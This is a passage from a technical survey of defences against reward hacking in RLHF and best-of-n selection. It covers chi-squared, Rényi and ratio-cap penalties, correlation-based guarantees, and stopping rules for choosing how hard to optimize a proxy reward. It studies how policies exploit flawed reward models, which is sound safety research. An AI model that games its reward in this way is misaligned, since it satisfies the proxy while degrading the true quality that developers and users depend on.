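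Huang and colleagues use the same weights at inference, without training a new policy. Their method draws many responses, estimates the threshold, and accepts each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. With a well-chosen β, its regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower limit in the previous section up to a constant. Reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces this upper limit by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of four for best-of-n. Drawing more responses doesn't make the result worse, because β rather than the number of responses determines how hard the method selects. Choosing β well requires estimates of ε and C\*, and C\* is hard to estimate on open-ended tasks.

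Chi-squared divergence also leads to a simpler condition on the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)},$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. If the proxy rises by more than the right-hand side, true utility must have risen. This has the same form as the finite KL-budget condition, but a standard deviation takes the place of the tail. The uncapped power-law error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so no policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 can raise its mean by more than 0.12. A KL budget of 0.02 nats sets no limit at all.

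The standard deviation is also easier to estimate. A typical sample of 30,000 power-law errors would give about 0.81, within a tenth of the true value, whereas the same sample could underestimate the quantity in the KL-budget condition by a factor of 30 or more. But a sample can still miss very rare, very large errors. In the earlier example, where one output in a million has an error of 10 million, the standard deviation would be about 10,000, but most samples would not include that error.

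### A guarantee from correlation

The last inequality counts all error as potentially harmful, even error that only exaggerates true differences in quality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by assuming only that the proxy and true utility have a known positive correlation ρ under the reference policy.

To derive their bound, subtract the reference mean from each quantity and divide by its standard deviation:

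$$\tilde U = \frac{U-\mathbb{E}_Q[U]}{\sigma_U}, \qquad \tilde V = \frac{V-\mathbb{E}_Q[V]}{\sigma_V}.$$

Then split the standardized proxy into a part along true utility and a remainder W:

$$\tilde U = \rho\,\tilde V + W.$$

Under the reference policy, W has a mean of zero, no correlation with V, and a variance of 1 − ρ². Averaging both sides over the optimized policy P gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde V] = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U] - \mathbb{E}_P[W]\right).$$

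The developer can measure the proxy's gain but not the remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the remainder to its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde V] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(P\|Q)}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the gain in true utility, measured in standard deviations. The derivation requires only that both variances are finite and that P never produces an output that Q cannot. It does not assume independence or light tails.

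For best-of-n without ties, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n−1) − 1. Suppose the scores are normal and ρ = 0.9. At n = 16, the highest score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the chi-squared divergence is 7.26. The remainder can account for at most √(0.19 × 7.26), or 1.17, so true utility rises by at least (1.77 − 1.17)/0.9, or 0.66 standard deviations. At n = 64, the highest score averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but the remainder can account for up to 2.44, so the bound no longer guarantees that true utility rises.

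Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter version:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde V] \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)-\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U]^2}.$$

It comes from splitting true utility into a part along the proxy and a remainder, instead of splitting the proxy along true utility. The remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the policy's change that is linear in the proxy cannot affect it. Subtracting the squared proxy gain from the divergence removes this linear part. The table compares the two guarantees with the outcome if the proxy and true utility were jointly normal.

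| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Actual gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | None | None | 2.11 |

A correlation of 0.9 is too weak to guarantee any improvement at n = 64. A true utility can have exactly this correlation and still make best-of-64 do 0.10 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. In one such case, outputs scoring 1.5 standard deviations above the mean have a true utility of 1.7, but those scoring 3 above it have a true utility of −1.7. The correlation stays high because so few outputs score that high.

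Both guarantees disappear at the same n. With normal scores, best-of-n needs a correlation above 0.42 at n = 4 to keep them, 0.76 at n = 16, 0.91 at n = 64 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. Using a different policy helps very little. At a correlation of 0.9, no policy has a guaranteed gain above 0.81 standard deviations, and best-of-8 comes close to that.

The bound settles one case that the KL-budget check left open. In the original three-response example, the correlation is 0.88. For best-of-four selection, the first bound guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.08, and the tighter bound guarantees at least 0.10, which is the actual gain.

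### Measuring the correlation

The guarantee's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate of ρ, which requires measuring true utility or a stand-in for it. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling a sample of reference outputs, computing the correlation, and using the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 labels give a correlation of 0.90, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.93, and using the lower end reduces the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues at n = 16 from 0.66 to 0.43. With 1,000 labels, the guarantee would be 0.59.

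The labels have to be numerical ratings because accuracy on pairwise choices doesn't determine correlation. For jointly normal variables, ordering 86% of random pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, but with other distributions, the same accuracy can correspond to a different correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a reward model trained to predict ratings has a correlation of at least 1 − ε if its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of true utility. A mean squared error of at most a tenth of that variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

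Random mistakes in the labels make the measured correlation too low, so the resulting guarantee is conservative. Mistakes that the labels share with the proxy make the correlation too high and the guarantee too strong. For example, if the labels and the proxy both equal V + B, where B is independent of V and has the same variance, the measured correlation is 1, but the proxy's true correlation with V is 0.71.

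A sample can also miss rare disasters that greatly lower the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 on ordinary outputs, but one output in a million has an ordinary score and a true utility 3,000 standard deviations below the mean. Including these outputs lowers the correlation to 0.28. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them, so the interval would stay near 0.9.

### Training with a chi-squared penalty

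Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound in training by maximizing the proxy minus $\sigma_U\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. The reference policy scores zero on the corresponding bound, so an exact optimizer with a correct ρ never ends up worse than the reference policy, though it may not end up better. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a case where some policy raises both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound does not guarantee an improvement for any policy.

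They tested the penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a tomato-watering robot, and in RLHF with a larger reward model as the gold reward. In RLHF, the gold reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. It also depends on using the true reward to choose each method's best penalty strength, which Liu and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

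When actions affect later situations, a penalty that compares only action probabilities can miss large changes in outcomes. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the probabilities of individual actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. They prove that, in general, no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can differ greatly for agents that use tools over many steps.

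Outside the simplest settings, the penalty on situations requires an estimate of how much more often the new policy reaches each one than the reference policy does. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell the two policies apart. Liu and colleagues found that in the original traffic experiment the classifier's loss stayed near 1.4, the value random guessing gives. With longer training, the loss fell below 0.2, and the new policy visited fewer situations that the reference policy never reached. Language models don't need the classifier because their probabilities can be computed directly, but a few rare responses can still dominate the average of P/Q.

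Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their tighter bound directly. In RLHF, at an assumed correlation of 0.4, this raised the worst-case change from −1.84 to −0.10 standard deviations. The gold reward was 16.32, compared with 16.51 for the earlier method and 15.97 for the reference policy. True reward rose in all five environments, which supports the penalty as a practical method. But the worst-case change was negative in every environment, below the zero that the unchanged reference policy would have scored, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement for any of the trained policies.

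Adding knowledge about the goal can strengthen the guarantee. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a sum of the proxy's own features with unknown nonnegative weights, the worst-case change became positive: 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward could include features that the proxy lacked. The developer then has to check that the list of features is complete, and many arguments for expecting Goodhart's law assume that it isn't.

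### Rényi regularization

Zhang and colleagues study a family of penalties that includes both KL and a close relative of chi-squared. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Higher values of α put more weight on outputs that the policy has made much more likely.

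With a limit on this divergence, the optimal policy normally gives zero probability to outputs with U below a threshold t, and multiplies the probability of each output above it by a constant times $(U-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. In an earlier example, stretching two scores to 256 and 1 made the first response about 10¹¹⁰ times as favored as the second under a KL penalty with β = 1. For the same scores and a threshold of 0, this factor is 256 when α = 2 and 16 when α = 3.

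Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that the probability of a centered reward larger than x falls at least as fast as $2e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$, where a θ below 1 again allows heavy tails. For every policy P,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\mathbb{E}_Q[U] \le C\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\alpha(P\|Q)+C_{\alpha,\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

where $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant that depends on the order and the tail. A limited Rényi divergence therefore limits how far the proxy can rise, which a limited KL divergence does not do for heavy tails. Power laws have heavier tails than the theorem allows, but at order 2 the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers those with a finite variance.

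The theorem's bound is loose at small divergences, since it is more than 2C even when P equals Q and the actual gain is zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound, $\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}$, is zero when P equals Q, so it is more useful for a policy that has moved only slightly. At large divergences it grows exponentially with $D_2$, and the theorem's bound can be tighter.

A limit on proxy gain does not show that true utility rises. If X = −2V, the proxy X + V is −V, so every proxy gain is an equal loss of true utility, and a policy can satisfy any Rényi limit while lowering true utility. Applying the theorem to −V limits the size of that loss if the lower tail of true utility meets the theorem's condition. To show that true utility rises, the developer still needs a correlation or other evidence linking it to the proxy.

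Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the artificially stretched rewards described earlier. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and then leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They saw the same pattern when they created heavy tails by adding random noise to the reward instead of stretching it. They also trained a policy to exploit a reward model. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the gold reward eventually fell while the target reward kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and both rewards leveled off.

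These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the penalty. All the main runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence and never falls as the order rises, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a differently shaped one. Comparing them with KL runs at a larger β would help separate the two effects.

### Capping how much more likely an output may become

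As α goes to infinity, Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q. Limiting it means that no output may become more than k times as likely as before. Kwa's follow-up post suggested a cap of this kind on single actions. The guarantee is simple: for any measure of harm that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{harm}] \le k\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{harm}].$$

If the reference policy produces a disaster once in a million responses and k = 100, the optimized policy produces one at most once in 10,000, however wrong the proxy is. Best-of-n satisfies the cap with k = n. Drawing at random from the top 1/k of outputs also satisfies it.

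The cap has to apply to whole responses. If each token may become 1.1 times as likely, a 500-token response may become about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely.

The reference policy's own rate of harm remains to be checked. If a sample of 30,000 outputs with no harmful ones puts this rate below 1 in 10,000, a cap of 100 keeps the optimized policy's rate below 1%, while a KL budget of 1 nat allows up to 16%. The cap limits harm but doesn't show that the policy improves.

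### Stopping before quality falls

A developer can also keep the reward and the penalty but optimize less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives an early stopping rule with a proof. It represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and a reward as a direction in the same space. Training first moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, it slides along the edge, and its direction of movement turns away from the proxy's.

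Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. As long as each step is less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, it is less than 90° from the true reward's, so true reward rises. If θ is 26°, training can continue until a step is 64° from the proxy's direction. Because the rule has to work for every true reward within θ of the proxy, it may stop training while the actual true reward is still rising. The rule requires an upper limit on one angle instead of knowledge of the error, but the developer still has to estimate that limit from information about the true reward, as with a correlation.

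Khalaf and colleagues use labels more directly. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the strength of selection at which expected true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, let u be an output's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and g(u) its average true utility. The rate at which expected utility changes with n is

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\!\left[g(u)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\log u\right)\right],$$

where u has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The expression in parentheses is positive for high-ranking outputs and negative for the rest. At n = 12 it changes sign at the 92nd percentile, so increasing n moves probability from outputs below that rank to those above it. The best n is where the gain above exactly offsets the loss below.

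In the earlier example, where an answer is right only if it ranks between the 80th and 98th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, the rate reaches zero near n = 12, where accuracy is 72%, and again near n = 264, where accuracy is at its lowest. A search therefore has to find a zero where the rate changes from positive to negative. The method needs labels for outputs that rank as high as those it will select, and prompts like those in later use. It assumes nothing about the tail or independence. Where answers can be checked, the labels are easy to get. On other tasks, the method finds the best n for the stand-in, which may not be the best for true utility.

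The *Best-of-Tails* method of Hsu and colleagues chooses how hard to select without using labels. For each prompt, it selects more cautiously when κ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum of 1. This might help because the best of n responses typically scores about $n^{-\kappa}$ below that maximum.

| κ | Typical shortfall, n = 10 | Typical shortfall, n = 100 | Score gained by the extra samples |
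|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If the reward model's errors are typically around 0.05, the extra samples are worthwhile at κ = 0.5. At κ = 2, they add less than a typical error, so the top response may win mainly because the reward model overrated it.

The scores alone cannot show how large the errors are. Two reward models could produce the same set of scores, with one giving the highest scores to the best answers and the other to the worst, and the method would be equally cautious with both. The method can reduce needless exposure to error, but showing that selection improves true utility still requires labels. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule has the same limitation, since it relies on the higher-scoring group of answers being the right one.

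### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What still has to hold | How far a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the reward | The proxy cannot rise past the ceiling; under a vanishing KL penalty, the optimal policy matches selection at the ceiling | Outputs at the ceiling are good on average; the goal doesn't depend on rare extremes | Well for the first, by labeling outputs at the ceiling; the second needs knowledge of the task |
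| Chi-squared penalty with a correlated proxy | True utility rises by at least a computable amount, if the bound is positive | The correlation with true utility is at least the assumed value; the divergence estimate is accurate | Fairly well on ordinary outputs; poorly for rare disasters and shared mistakes |
| Rényi penalty | Proxy gain stays limited even for many heavy-tailed rewards | The reward's tail meets the theorem's condition; separate evidence links the proxy to true utility | Partly, since samples miss the extreme tail; the link needs labels |
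| Cap of k on each response's probability ratio | Average harm rises at most k-fold | Harm is rare enough under the reference policy | Well, down to rates of about 3 divided by the sample size |
| Stopping by angle | True reward rises at every step until training stops | The angle between the proxy and the true reward is below the assumed limit | Only with information about the true reward |
| Choosing n from labels | The chosen n is a local best for the labeled prompts, up to sampling error | Later prompts are similar, and the stand-in ranks outputs as true utility would | Well on checkable tasks; only as well as the stand-in elsewhere |
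| Tail-dependent selection | Selection becomes more cautious when many scores are close to the maximum | Higher scores mean better outputs, by more than the size of the errors | Not from scores alone; labels can test it |
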